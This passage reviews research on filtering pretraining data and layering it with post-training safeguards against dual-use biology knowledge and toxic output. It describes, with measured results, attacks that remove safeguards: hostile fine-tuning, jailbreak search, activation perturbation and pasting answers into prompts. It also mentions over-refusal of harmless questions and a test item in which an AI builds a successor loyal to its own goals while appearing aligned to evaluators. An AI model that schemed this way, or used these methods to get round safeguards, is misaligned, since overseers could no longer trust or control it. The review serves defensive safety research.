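O'Brien and colleagues pretrained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, half of it academic writing and instruction examples. For the filtered models, they repeated a little of the text left after filtering so that every model trained on a total of 550 billion tokens.

To build the blocklist, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers on dual-use biology. They kept a term only if those papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in their collection of biology papers. The strictest filter removed every document with two or more terms on the blocklist, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents.

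The two-stage filter passed documents flagged by the blocklist to a classifier and kept the ones classified as harmless. For one model, the researchers used the blocklist alone in pretraining and both stages in midtraining. Adding the classifier reduced the share of midtraining documents removed to 4.96%.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP's biology questions, which are easier to guess than they look. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, and three other language models all correctly answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions from the four options alone. The team dropped those 405 and added a second test, which shows the model only the question and checks which of the four answers it assigns the highest probability. Random guessing gets 25% on either test.

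| Training data | Multiple choice | Options hidden | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, then two stages in midtraining | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

When the options were hidden, filtering lowered the models' scores to about chance. On multiple choice, it removed only 42% to 50% of the above-chance score. Some of the remaining score may come from skilled guessing, since dropping the 405 questions probably didn't remove every clue. In the arithmetic above, the filter made p much smaller but may not have made it zero.

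### Circuit breaking as the second layer

The post-training layer in this experiment was circuit breaking, which adds small trainable matrices at several depths of the network. These are trained to keep the model's internal activations the same on harmless text and to turn them at right angles to their original direction on harmful text, so that later parts of the network can't use the information the activations would normally carry.

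A second version added latent adversarial training. While training the safeguard, the researchers disturbed the model's internal activity in whatever way made the unwanted answer most likely, and trained the model to resist giving it.

Circuit breaking makes a model bad at answering harmful questions, whereas ordinary refusal training teaches it to recognize and decline them. In this experiment, q is the probability that circuit breaking fails to disrupt the model's use of the knowledge.

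Without any attack, the two layers did about equally well. Circuit breaking was slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering was slightly better when the answer options were hidden.

### What each attack broke

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models through the prompt, the internal activity and the weights. The last column of the table restates the results in terms of p and q, but only roughly, because a test score isn't a probability of harm.

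| Attack | Filter alone | Circuit breaking alone | Effect on p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 worked examples in the prompt | Weaker | Stronger | Mostly raises p |
| Text found by automated search, added to the prompt | Stronger on average | Weaker | Mostly raises q |
| Disturbing the model's internal activity | Stronger with options hidden | Stronger on multiple choice, with adversarial training | Depends on the test |
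| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | Holds | Fails quickly | Pushes q towards 1 |
| Fine-tuning on dual-use biology papers | Most resistant | Fails much sooner | Pushes q up quickly and p slowly |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Fails | Holds | Pushes p towards 1 |
| Fine-tuning, with the answer in the prompt | Fails | Fails | Pushes both towards 1 |

The fine-tuning results give the strongest case for filtering. The researchers trained the models on up to 305 million tokens from the dual-use papers, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as the models with only post-training safeguards. The researchers found no earlier fine-tuning attack this long on a model with at least a billion parameters.

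The attack still took little compute. One run took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and the researchers point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. That figure probably overstates the difficulty here, since it includes the cost of writing the tests, and the papers used in the attack came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research. Material that would help someone build a weapon may be much harder to collect, but we can't tell how much harder from this experiment.

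For the test with answers in the prompt, the researchers had another model write 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers. Each question was hard for a non-expert to answer unaided but easy with the summary. When the prompt included the summary, the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well, but the circuit-broken models did badly.

Each layer made up for a serious weakness in the other. Combining them also made the models more resistant to worked examples and to disturbances of their internal activity than either layer did alone. On the other tests, models with both layers did about as well as models with one, though they may have resisted hostile fine-tuning slightly better.

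Fine-tuning a model and then putting the answers in its prompt defeated every model. Neither attack makes the other harder. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which is free, was enough to break circuit breaking when that was the only safeguard, and anyone who has the relevant papers can paste them into the prompt. The second layer therefore makes an attacker do two things, neither very difficult with open weights. A company that keeps its weights private is better protected, because its users can paste in documents but normally can't retrain the model without its permission.

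O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the dual-use papers with errors and mixed the results into midtraining. One version had errors meant to fool non-experts, and the other was close to nonsense. Neither was convincingly better than filtering alone, and training on the false papers often raised scores on the biology tests. The researchers suspect that even false biology text helped the models guess. They also think that errors introduced one document at a time may not add up to a coherent false belief.

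### What the experiment can't show

O'Brien and colleagues skipped instruction tuning, so none of these models was a chat assistant, and none had refusals for a jailbreak to get around. Refusal training might fail more or less often than circuit breaking, and in different situations. The experiment gives evidence about how filtering combines with one post-training method, circuit breaking, which is not the main protection for Beam or gpt-oss.

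Rathi and Radford did train refusals into their medically filtered models. With token removal, the model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did. With document filtering, it refused harmless questions nearly as often as medical ones. A filter can therefore change q as well as p, even before anyone attacks the model. But the experiment tested only whether the refusals generalised to new questions, not whether they would withstand an attack.

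O'Brien and colleagues tested factual knowledge as a proxy for weapons knowledge, not whether a model could plan laboratory work or help someone recover from a failed experiment. Their blocklist also came from the same collection of papers as their fine-tuning attack, and that collection includes papers used to write the test questions. The filter was therefore unusually well matched to the material it needed to remove. A developer guarding against dangers it hasn't fully listed should expect worse results.

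The models were also weak for their size. On the harder multiple-choice questions, the unfiltered model scored 43%, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored about 65%. A stronger model might infer more of the missing biology from the data left after filtering. The attacks also show only the minimum that can be recovered, since a better attacker might have recovered more.

### Harms that don't need rare knowledge

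In this two-layer model, filtering works against biological weapons because building one requires facts that appear in relatively few documents. A filter can't make p small for a behaviour that almost any fluent model can produce, such as writing insults, so the risk there is close to q.

O'Brien and colleagues looked for this difference in two chat models with 1.7 billion weights each. Maini and colleagues had trained one on ordinary data and the other on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues attacked both models with jailbreaks and fine-tuning, then had GPT-4o judge whether the models tried to comply with 250 harmful requests and whether their answers would have worked.

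The filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance. Circuit breaking worked on both models. For these requests, the filter did little to reduce p and may have raised q. If it did raise q, adding the filter could make the combined model less safe.

From this, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can durably keep knowledge out of a model, but not propensities such as toxicity or a willingness to attempt harmful requests. This explanation fits both sets of results, but they also came from models of different sizes, with different filters, training and tests, so the kind of harm may not be the only reason for the difference. Both models were also small, and the researchers warn against assuming that larger ones would behave the same way.

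Harmful requests often succeed only if the model is both willing and able to help. This is true of a request for help with a pathogen, so a developer should expect alignment training and data mitigation to each protect strongly against it. A request for an abusive message depends mostly on the model's willingness, so protection should come mainly from alignment training.

### How quickly filtered models relearn

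Later experiments support the finding that filtering resists fine-tuning better than post-training methods do, but their results differ on how much better. The differences matter because *Deep Ignorance* has become a standard reference. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes data curation as a state-of-the-art method for keeping modified models safe and cites the tenfold improvement from *Deep Ignorance*. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences available, but recommends combining it with others because a model can still use dangerous information from a search. Such endorsements add little evidence when they rest on the same few experiments.

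Rathi and Radford compared their filtered models with one that had gone through RMU, a method meant to remove a trained model's knowledge of a subject. RMU pushes the model's internal activity on that subject towards a random direction and is meant to leave everything else unchanged. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion weights, the model with token removal needed 13 times as much training as the RMU model, but the one with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much.

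That last figure is far from tenfold, although O'Brien and colleagues also filtered whole documents. The two experiments differ in subject, model size, post-training method and test. A developer can't assume that removing documents will increase the resources an attacker needs tenfold for every kind of knowledge.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested something closer to two layers. They removed the documents most related to medicine from the training data, up to 20% of all tokens, and then applied RMU to the filtered model. They also tried an alternative in which, after every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step on some of the removed documents that made the next token less probable instead of more probable. They measured how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

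| Model size | Filter plus RMU, relative to filter alone | Filter plus reversed training, relative to filter alone |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million weights | 1.34 times as many tokens | 3.05 times |
| 224 million | 1.43 times | 4.07 times |
| 521 million | 1.40 times | 13.53 times |
| 1.03 billion | 1.47 times | 20.36 times |

At the largest size, the model given RMU after training was much worse at medical questions than the model with only a filter, but an attacker needed just 47% more text to restore its performance. This is consistent with the arithmetic if fine-tuning pushed q to 1 almost immediately.

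Reversed training held up much better and did little harm to the models' general abilities. It doesn't fit neatly into either layer, because it takes place during pretraining but uses the removed documents as examples of what not to learn. Glarou and Jaggi conclude that suppressing an ability should be part of designing the base model rather than left until after pretraining.

Both models still caught up after little training on medical text. The largest filtered model needed about 100,000 tokens, and the one with reversed training needed 2.09 million, about 0.01% of its pretraining tokens. They may have caught up partly by learning how medical papers are written rather than by learning medicine. After a longer attack, the model with reversed training still scored lower on medical questions than the one with only a filter, but by then it was no better protected than a model with token filtering.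 Nobody has tried the method on models of commercial size or on weapons knowledge.

### A challenge to the fine-tuning result

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) raise the most serious objection in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that the absence of knowledge from a model's weights can't by itself guarantee that the model will be slow to learn it.

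They prove this with a toy model that has one adjustable number, a. The input X is either −1 or +1, the correct answer is X itself, and the model outputs aX. If a is 0, the model always outputs 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. The loss for every example is

$$L(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$$

At a = 0 the slope is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves a to 1, and the model is then right every time. Before that step, it had learned nothing about the task but already had everything else it needed. A language model that has never read a dangerous paper could be in a similar position if it has learned most of the relevant concepts from ordinary biology. The toy model doesn't show whether any real model is in that position.

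Rosati and colleagues then tested the 6.9-billion-weight models from *Deep Ignorance*. They rewrote some of the weights in an equivalent form, which leaves a model's answers unchanged but can alter how fast it learns. After 293 training updates on WMDP biology questions, the rewritten filtered model got 69.3% of its training questions right, compared with 68.9% for the original unfiltered model and 58.5% for the original filtered one. A different rewrite made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one.

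The result is evidence against the claim that missing knowledge alone explains the resistance, but weaker evidence that filtering gives no protection. On questions left out of training, the rewritten filtered model scored 54%, compared with 60% for the unfiltered model, though scores varied by several points across only three runs. The main comparison is also between a sped-up filtered model and an unfiltered model in its original form, whereas an attacker could look for the fastest form of either. Training for 293 updates on test questions is also a very different attack from training for 10,000 steps on scientific papers.

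Rosati and colleagues suggest in places that filtering may have little or no effect on resistance. In their discussion, they are more cautious, treating the result as a limit on what can be guaranteed and accepting that filtering may still slow an attack. The cautious reading fits their evidence better. Under either reading, anyone who reports that a safeguard withstood a certain number of steps should also show that the attacker couldn't easily have reduced that number.

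### Evidence from released models

gpt-oss is the closest thing to a test of both layers in a released product. When Wallace and colleagues trained away its refusals, they also trained it to search the web while answering biology questions. This is close to the combination that defeated every model in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment.

OpenAI succeeded in removing the refusals from gpt-oss, which confirms that a well-funded attacker can push q to about 1 in a released model. The result doesn't show how much the filter slowed the attack, because OpenAI didn't run the same attack on a version of gpt-oss trained without the filter.

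DNA models don't hold conversations, so their developers can't rely on trained refusals and must depend mostly on data filtering. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) covers Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers left some dual-use data out of its training. Without any fine-tuning, a simple classifier attached to the model's internal activity predicted the effects of mutations and the virulence of viruses about as well as a model trained without data filtering. So even where filtering is the main safeguard, a model may retain some useful information about what its developers tried to leave out. But Evo 2 learns from DNA sequences, so it may infer missing information more easily than a model that learns facts from text.

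### A test that would settle it

To test whether the layers work independently in a production model, a developer would need four versions that differ only in their safeguards: one with neither layer, one with only the filter, one with only alignment training, and one with both. This requires two pretraining runs, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered. The developer can then copy each model and give alignment training to only one of the two copies. All four versions would need the same general training as assistants, or the comparison would also reflect differences in how well they follow instructions.

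Testers would put the same harmful requests to each version and record how often it gives an answer that would really help. Call this rate R, with F for the filter, A for alignment training and 0 for neither. If the layers work independently, each should reduce the rate by the same proportion whether or not the other is present. The quantity to calculate is

$$I = \frac{R_{FA}\,R_{0}}{R_F\,R_A}$$

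A value of 1 means the layers are independent. A higher value means they tend to fail on the same requests, and a lower value means each makes the other more effective.

Suppose a model with neither layer helps with 80% of harmful requests, a model with only data filtering helps with 16%, and a model with only alignment training helps with 8%. Filtering alone cuts the rate to a fifth, and alignment training alone cuts it to a tenth. If the layers work independently, a model with both would help with a fiftieth of 80%, which is 1.6%, or 32 of 2,000 requests. If it helped with 6.4% instead, or 128 requests, that would be four times as many as expected from independent layers. Testers could easily tell those results apart. For a well-protected model that fails once in 10,000 attempts, they would need far more requests, or attacks strong enough to make failures common.

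The developer should calculate I separately for plain requests, jailbreaks, supplied documents, fine-tuning, and fine-tuning with documents, because its value probably depends on the attack. For attacks on the weights, testers should also record how much money, expertise and data each success took. For fine-tuning with documents, I could be near 1 simply because neither layer reduces harm, so the four rates matter as much as the ratio. The tests should include dangers that weren't on the list used to build the safeguards, since those are the most likely to get past both layers.

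Like any test of a data filter, this one requires a second pretraining run, which is expensive. In *Deep Ignorance*, a run took about five days on 128 processors, and the computing contract for all the pretraining came to $476,000. A run for a model like Beam would cost far more. A developer could instead run the full comparison on several smaller models and check whether I changes steadily with model size.

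For a full-size model, the developer could avoid a second full pretraining run by training a copy of the filtered base model on the removed documents, then giving both models the same safety training. The copy wouldn't perfectly reproduce an unfiltered model, because knowledge added at the end may be stored differently in the weights from knowledge learned throughout pretraining.

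## Does removing harmful data make alignment easier or harder?

Removing harmful text from the training data makes a model less likely to produce it, so alignment training should have less to correct. But a model that has seen very little of it may be bad at recognising what it should refuse. Rathi and Radford credit this worry to a 2021 essay by J. Wu, *Filtering vs finetuning*.

Under the standard formula for reinforcement learning, filtering should help, because a model that starts out less likely to give a harmful response also ends up less likely to give one. The filtered model can end up worse than an unfiltered one only if the same training changes it less, which could happen if it is worse at telling harmful text from harmless text.

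### What toxicity filters cost

Most of the early evidence is about toxic language, meaning text rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion weights on C4, a public collection of cleaned web pages. They scored the documents with Perspective, an automatic toxicity classifier, and removed those above a threshold.

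The strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. The researchers gave the models toxic prompts and sampled 25 continuations per prompt. The unfiltered model produced at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the prompts, compared with 41% for the filtered model.

Filtering also made the model worse at predicting text. Its loss rose by 7% on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 34% on those most likely to be. It rose more on sentences about actresses than on those about actors, and more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in the English associated with white users.

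A cruder filter had already removed every page from C4 that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) estimated that this blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. In a sample of the removed documents, only 31% belonged to groups of largely sexual text. Others were about medicine, law or politics, and pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed.

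Leaving toxicity to a later stage doesn't always avoid this problem. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) left GPT-2's pretraining data unchanged and reduced the model's toxicity afterwards, by fine-tuning it or controlling its output. One method roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, but raised it by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

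Xu and colleagues attribute the bias in these methods to the labelled examples behind them. Annotators often misjudge African American English as toxic, and many toxic comments are attacks on minorities, so a classifier learns to associate both the dialect and mentions of minorities with toxicity. A developer who uses the same labels in post-training will introduce the same bias.

### Why Meta left toxic text in Llama 2

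According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta excluded some sites with a lot of personal information from the model's training data but did not filter out toxic text. The company wanted the model to be useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and it wanted to avoid accidentally erasing demographic groups from the data. It also claimed that models trained on less heavily filtered data needed fewer examples during safety tuning to become reasonably safe.

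That last claim is a practical version of the worry about recognition, but Meta gave no figures to support it. The work Meta cites doesn't settle the matter either. Welbl and colleagues trained a classifier on the model's internal activity to test whether filtering made toxicity harder to detect. The classifier's F1 fell modestly, from 0.78 to 0.73, with the strictest filter, but they didn't measure how many safety examples the model would need.

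Even if Meta was right, needing more safety examples might be a minor drawback. Safety examples were a tiny share of Beam's fine-tuning data, so a developer could add many more without raising the overall cost much. The problem would be more serious if extra examples couldn't make up for what the model had missed in pretraining.

Llama 2's base models were no less toxic than comparable ones, and Meta suspected that its light data filtering was the reason. It told developers to deploy the models only after significant safety tuning. Meta's later model, Muse Spark, relies partly on data filtering, at least to guard against requests about weapons.

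### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the recognition idea directly. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on a fixed amount of clean text from C4 plus varying amounts of toxic text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules. The toxic share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points.

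They then tried to make each model less toxic using a prompt asking for respectful output, SFT, DPO, and steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it generates text, without changing its weights. Perspective scored the output for toxicity from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts: ToxiGen, about minority groups, and RealToxicityPrompts, designed to draw out toxic continuations.

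| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean data | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

The model trained with 4chan data started out more toxic than the clean model but ended up less toxic under every treatment. DPO lowered the clean model's scores by about 5%, but it lowered the 4chan model's by 45% on ToxiGen and 72% on RealToxicityPrompts. SFT made a much smaller difference.

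More toxic text didn't always help. After steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan data rose to 10%, but started to increase at higher shares. Li and colleagues say developers would have to find the best share by experiment, and they don't recommend using 25%.

### Why toxic text might help

Li and colleagues' explanation starts from the idea that a model represents many concepts as directions in its internal activity. A model has more concepts to store than it has dimensions, so some of the directions have to overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as its greatest overlap with any other concept:

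$$E_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here v_i is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1. An entanglement of 0 means the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another. If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with an unrelated concept, pushing the activity 10 units away from toxicity also moves it 8 units along that concept's direction, so the developer can't push very hard without damaging something else.

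Researchers tested how training data affects entanglement, the extent to which a model stores different patterns in overlapping directions. They trained tiny models on 12 artificial patterns but gave them only four dimensions to store the patterns in. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, and adding examples of them moved their entanglement down towards the average. By analogy, a model that has seen little toxic text may store toxicity in a direction that it also uses for something more common.

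In the larger models, they used a less direct measure, training simple classifiers to distinguish toxic text from harmless text using the activity of each attention head, one of the small units a model uses to combine information from different words. With 25% 4chan data, the classifiers were slightly more accurate on average, and more of them were very accurate. This suggests that the model represented toxicity more clearly, but it doesn't prove that the direction was less entangled.

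As further evidence for the theory, steering could bring the model trained with 10% 4chan to a similar level of toxicity as the clean model with less damage to its general ability. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model was less toxic under weak steering than the clean model was under strong steering, and it had a lower loss on ordinary web text, 2.65 against 2.88. Under the strongest steering, the 4chan model's loss was higher, at 3.23, but this setting also removed much more toxicity from it than from the clean model.

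The experiment is weaker evidence about alignment training as developers practise it. The SFT and DPO data came from general collections of instructions and preferences, so we don't know whether dedicated safety examples would have closed the gap. Li and colleagues also relied on Perspective's scores, but Welbl and colleagues had human raters check the same tool and found that, after strong detoxification, most of the text it rated as very toxic was harmless.

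Li and colleagues also attacked the models with an automated search for prompts that produce harmful answers. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% of 200 requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the model trained with 4chan data, a difference of 15 requests that could be chance.

### How much toxic text is enough?

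Li and colleagues added toxic text to C4, but Welbl and colleagues removed it. Perspective rated only 0.6% of C4's documents as more likely toxic than not, so the two experiments cover very different ranges of toxic content.

Welbl and colleagues also tried a form of steering. It reduced the share of toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 87% to 76% for the unfiltered model, and from 41% to 37% for the model with the strictest filter. The interaction ratio I, which is 1 when two safeguards work independently, comes to

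$$I = \frac{0.37 \times 0.87}{0.41 \times 0.76} \approx 1.03$$

Filtering did not noticeably change how easy the model was to steer. When the model instead generated up to four continuations and a classifier chose a harmless one, the ratio was about 0.55, so filtering made this second safeguard more effective. The filtered model was less toxic in both cases.

If we treat the clean model in Li and colleagues' experiment as the filtered one, the same calculation for DPO gives about 1.7 on ToxiGen and 3.4 on RealToxicityPrompts. These figures are rough because they use average scores rather than failure rates, but they clearly support the opposite conclusion.

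Toxic text may be beneficial only when there is a lot of it. Meta's classifier flagged about 0.2% of the documents in Llama 2's pretraining data, so the toxic share of unfiltered web data would be far below 10%. A developer who wanted the benefit might have to add toxic text deliberately. But the two experiments used different models, steering methods and measures, so comparing them can't show how much toxic text is needed.

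### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Rathi and Radford tested the recognition idea on technical knowledge. They trained their largest filtered models to refuse medical questions from HealthSearchQA, a set of common health searches. They also trained the models to answer ordinary requests from Alpaca, to check that the models weren't just learning to refuse everything. They then tested the models on new questions from both sets.

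Token removal doubled the rate of medical refusals compared with the unfiltered model, without notably increasing refusals of ordinary requests. Loss masking slightly lowered the rate of medical refusals. Document filtering did worst, producing a model that could barely distinguish medical requests from ordinary ones.

Rathi and Radford suggest that the model with token removal learns to separate words that were in its training data from words that weren't. That is much easier than recognising toxicity, because removing toxic documents still leaves nearly all the words in an insult in the training data, in other contexts. The loss masking result fits this explanation, since that model's training still included the medical words as context and it gained no advantage.

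In a further test, small token-filtered models could tell medical text from other text about as well as unfiltered models, but they were much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse a whole subject, but would struggle to teach it to refuse only the dangerous part.

Refusing unfamiliar requests could also cause over-refusal. Alpaca's everyday requests were familiar to all the models, so the experiment doesn't show how a token-filtered model would treat a harmless question about an obscure subject. In biology, it might refuse both a vaccine researcher and someone asking about a weapon because both requests are unfamiliar.

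### Toxic style and technical knowledge

These results make sense if the effect of filtering depends on the kind of harm. Toxicity is a way of using ordinary words, so a model has to recognise it to avoid it, and a model that fails to recognise an insult may write one. But if a model never learned a laboratory procedure, it can output little of use even when it fails to refuse a request for it.

This reading also fits O'Brien and colleagues' finding that a chat model filtered for toxicity was more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance. But none of these experiments compared toxic language and technical knowledge using the same models, filters and safety training, so the difference could come from the methods rather than the type of harm.

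Filtering usually means removing whole documents. Doing this to medical data made refusals generalise badly, even though medicine is technical knowledge. Perhaps the model saw enough medical text in the remaining documents that the subject didn't stand out, but too little to understand it. The wording of the refusals may also have been part of the problem. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to produce a single refusal marker instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model rarely refused ordinary requests, though it still did slightly worse than the unfiltered model on medical ones.

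Some newer evidence concerns AI misbehavior, which is closer to toxicity than to technical knowledge because it doesn't always require rare facts. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights and asked them to choose between aligned and misaligned actions. Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out discussion of AI lowered this to 31%, and adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI raised it to 51%.

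After identical post-training, however, the model that had read the extra documents about misbehaviour chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that, as Li and colleagues proposed, seeing more bad behaviour might make it easier to target later. Another possibility is that the documents taught the model about both aligned and misaligned actions, because each document also explained why the AI had avoided the aligned one.

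The benefit wasn't reliable either. Tice and colleagues found that other ways of adding documents about misbehaviour left models more misaligned even after post-training, so a developer can't assume that alignment training will make bad examples useful. Some have tried to give the model the examples without teaching it to copy them, by rewriting harmful text or adding refusals to the pretraining data.

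## Can alignment be taught through the pretraining data?

Several research groups have tried to teach models some alignment before post-training by labelling harmful text, rewriting it, mixing refusals into the web data and generating documents about well-behaved AI. In small models, most of these methods made harmful behaviour rarer, and part of the improvement usually survived later training. Anthropic has published detailed results for its commercial models, but it adds its generated documents after pretraining.

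### Labels, rewriting and refusals

In 2023, Korbak and colleagues compared ordinary pretraining with filtering, labelling and three other methods that include each text's score in the training loss. They scored text for toxic language and personal data, and Python code for how well it followed the language's style guide. Badly styled code is harmless, but these methods can be applied to any property that a program can score.

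Models trained on labelled text were less toxic than fine-tuned models, according to the summary in *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). The models had only about 100 million weights. The labels may also have reduced general ability, which fell on one measure. *Aligning language models with human preferences* suggests that this happened because the test text came from GPT-3 and contained no labels.

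Maini and colleagues tried a more ambitious version on a model with 1.7 billion weights. They had a language model score a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5, then used two classifiers to score the rest. For each page they kept the higher of the two scores, which catches more harmful pages but also wrongly flags more safe ones.

Llama 3.1 8B rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3, adding context about why the subject is sensitive. One page showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynching was. Pages with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. The researchers then turned those dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.

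They also scattered a warning tag through unsafe text, at about 5% of positions. This allows a text generation method they call SafeBeam, which keeps several partial answers going, checks how likely the warning tag is to come next in each, and drops the half where it is most likely.

The researchers then gave all the models the same kind of post-training, including safety examples, and finally fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems. The table shows how often harmful prompts succeeded at each stage.

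| | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After safety training | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

Every column looks safe in the middle row, after safety training. Mathematics training then returned each rate nearly to its level before safety training. The comparison is rough because the researchers gave the base models half-finished harmful texts to continue and gave the later models requests. Still, safety pretraining seems to have helped mainly by lowering the rate the model returned to.

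Maini and colleagues call the increase for the safety-pretrained models marginal, but without SafeBeam the rate rose from 0.7% to 23.0%. SafeBeam accounts for nearly half of the headline reduction from 38.8% to 8.3%, and anyone who runs the model on their own machine can leave SafeBeam out.

They also measured the rate after mathematics fine-tuning as they added each kind of text.

| Pretraining data | Harmful prompts that succeeded |
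|---|---|
| Unmodified | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons | 23.0% |

Training only on the safest pages made the model less safe. This fits the suggestion from the toxic-data experiments that a model needs some exposure to harm to recognise it, although a narrower collection may also make the model worse in other ways. Most of the improvement came from rewriting and refusals. Refusals helped more than the moral lessons, whether the last figure is the 20.0% in the paper's text or the 23.0% in its chart, although the paper credits the moral lessons with the largest gain.

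When the researchers introduced the warning tag only in fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful prompts succeeded after the mathematics training, compared with about 8% for the full method. They conclude that the tag must be present from pretraining. But the model with the late tag had gone through standard pretraining, so it had also missed the rewritten pages and refusals. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the tag's timing.

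### When to start

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, using the same data and model size. The models switched from only safe text to a mixture with the rewritten pages and refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of their 600 billion training tokens, and one model never switched. They ran the experiment with and without warning tags.

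| Test | Best start, ordinary generation | Best start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After safety training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
| Automated search for jailbreaks | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

SafeBeam works only if the model can accurately predict where a warning tag belongs, so it makes sense that more practice helps. The models' internal activity supports this explanation, because a simple classifier could use it to separate harmful from harmless text most easily in models that had seen the tags from the beginning.

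It's less clear why ordinary generation benefits from a delay. Sam and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that a model has to learn the basics of language before it can learn much about safety, and that starting too early teaches it shallow rules.

The experiment also varies both when a model starts reading the safety mixture and how much of it the model reads. A model that switches after 20% of training reads the mixture for 480 billion tokens, and one that switches after 60% reads it for 240 billion. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety text didn't consistently make models safer, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. They are right, but quantity and timing could still have opposite effects. Giving every model the same number of safety tokens would show the effect of timing alone.

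Starting early did not obviously hurt general performance. Average scores on general benchmarks ranged from 35.6% to 37.2%, and the model that started at 0% scored highest. As in the earlier study, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary generation.

### What a model expects of AI

Pretraining text also contains a lot about AI, including stories in which humans lose control of malicious machines. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes the worry that this text shapes how AI agents expect AIs to behave, and that the agents then behave that way. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

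*Alignment Pretraining* tests the idea with 4,174 two-choice questions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the AI's own goals but appear aligned to evaluators.

Tice and colleagues drew 2,671 of the questions from articles and similar sources about AI safety. For each of these, they generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the aligned action, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents imitated research papers, news reports, science fiction and other genres. When added to a model's training text, either set made up about 1% of it. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

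| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

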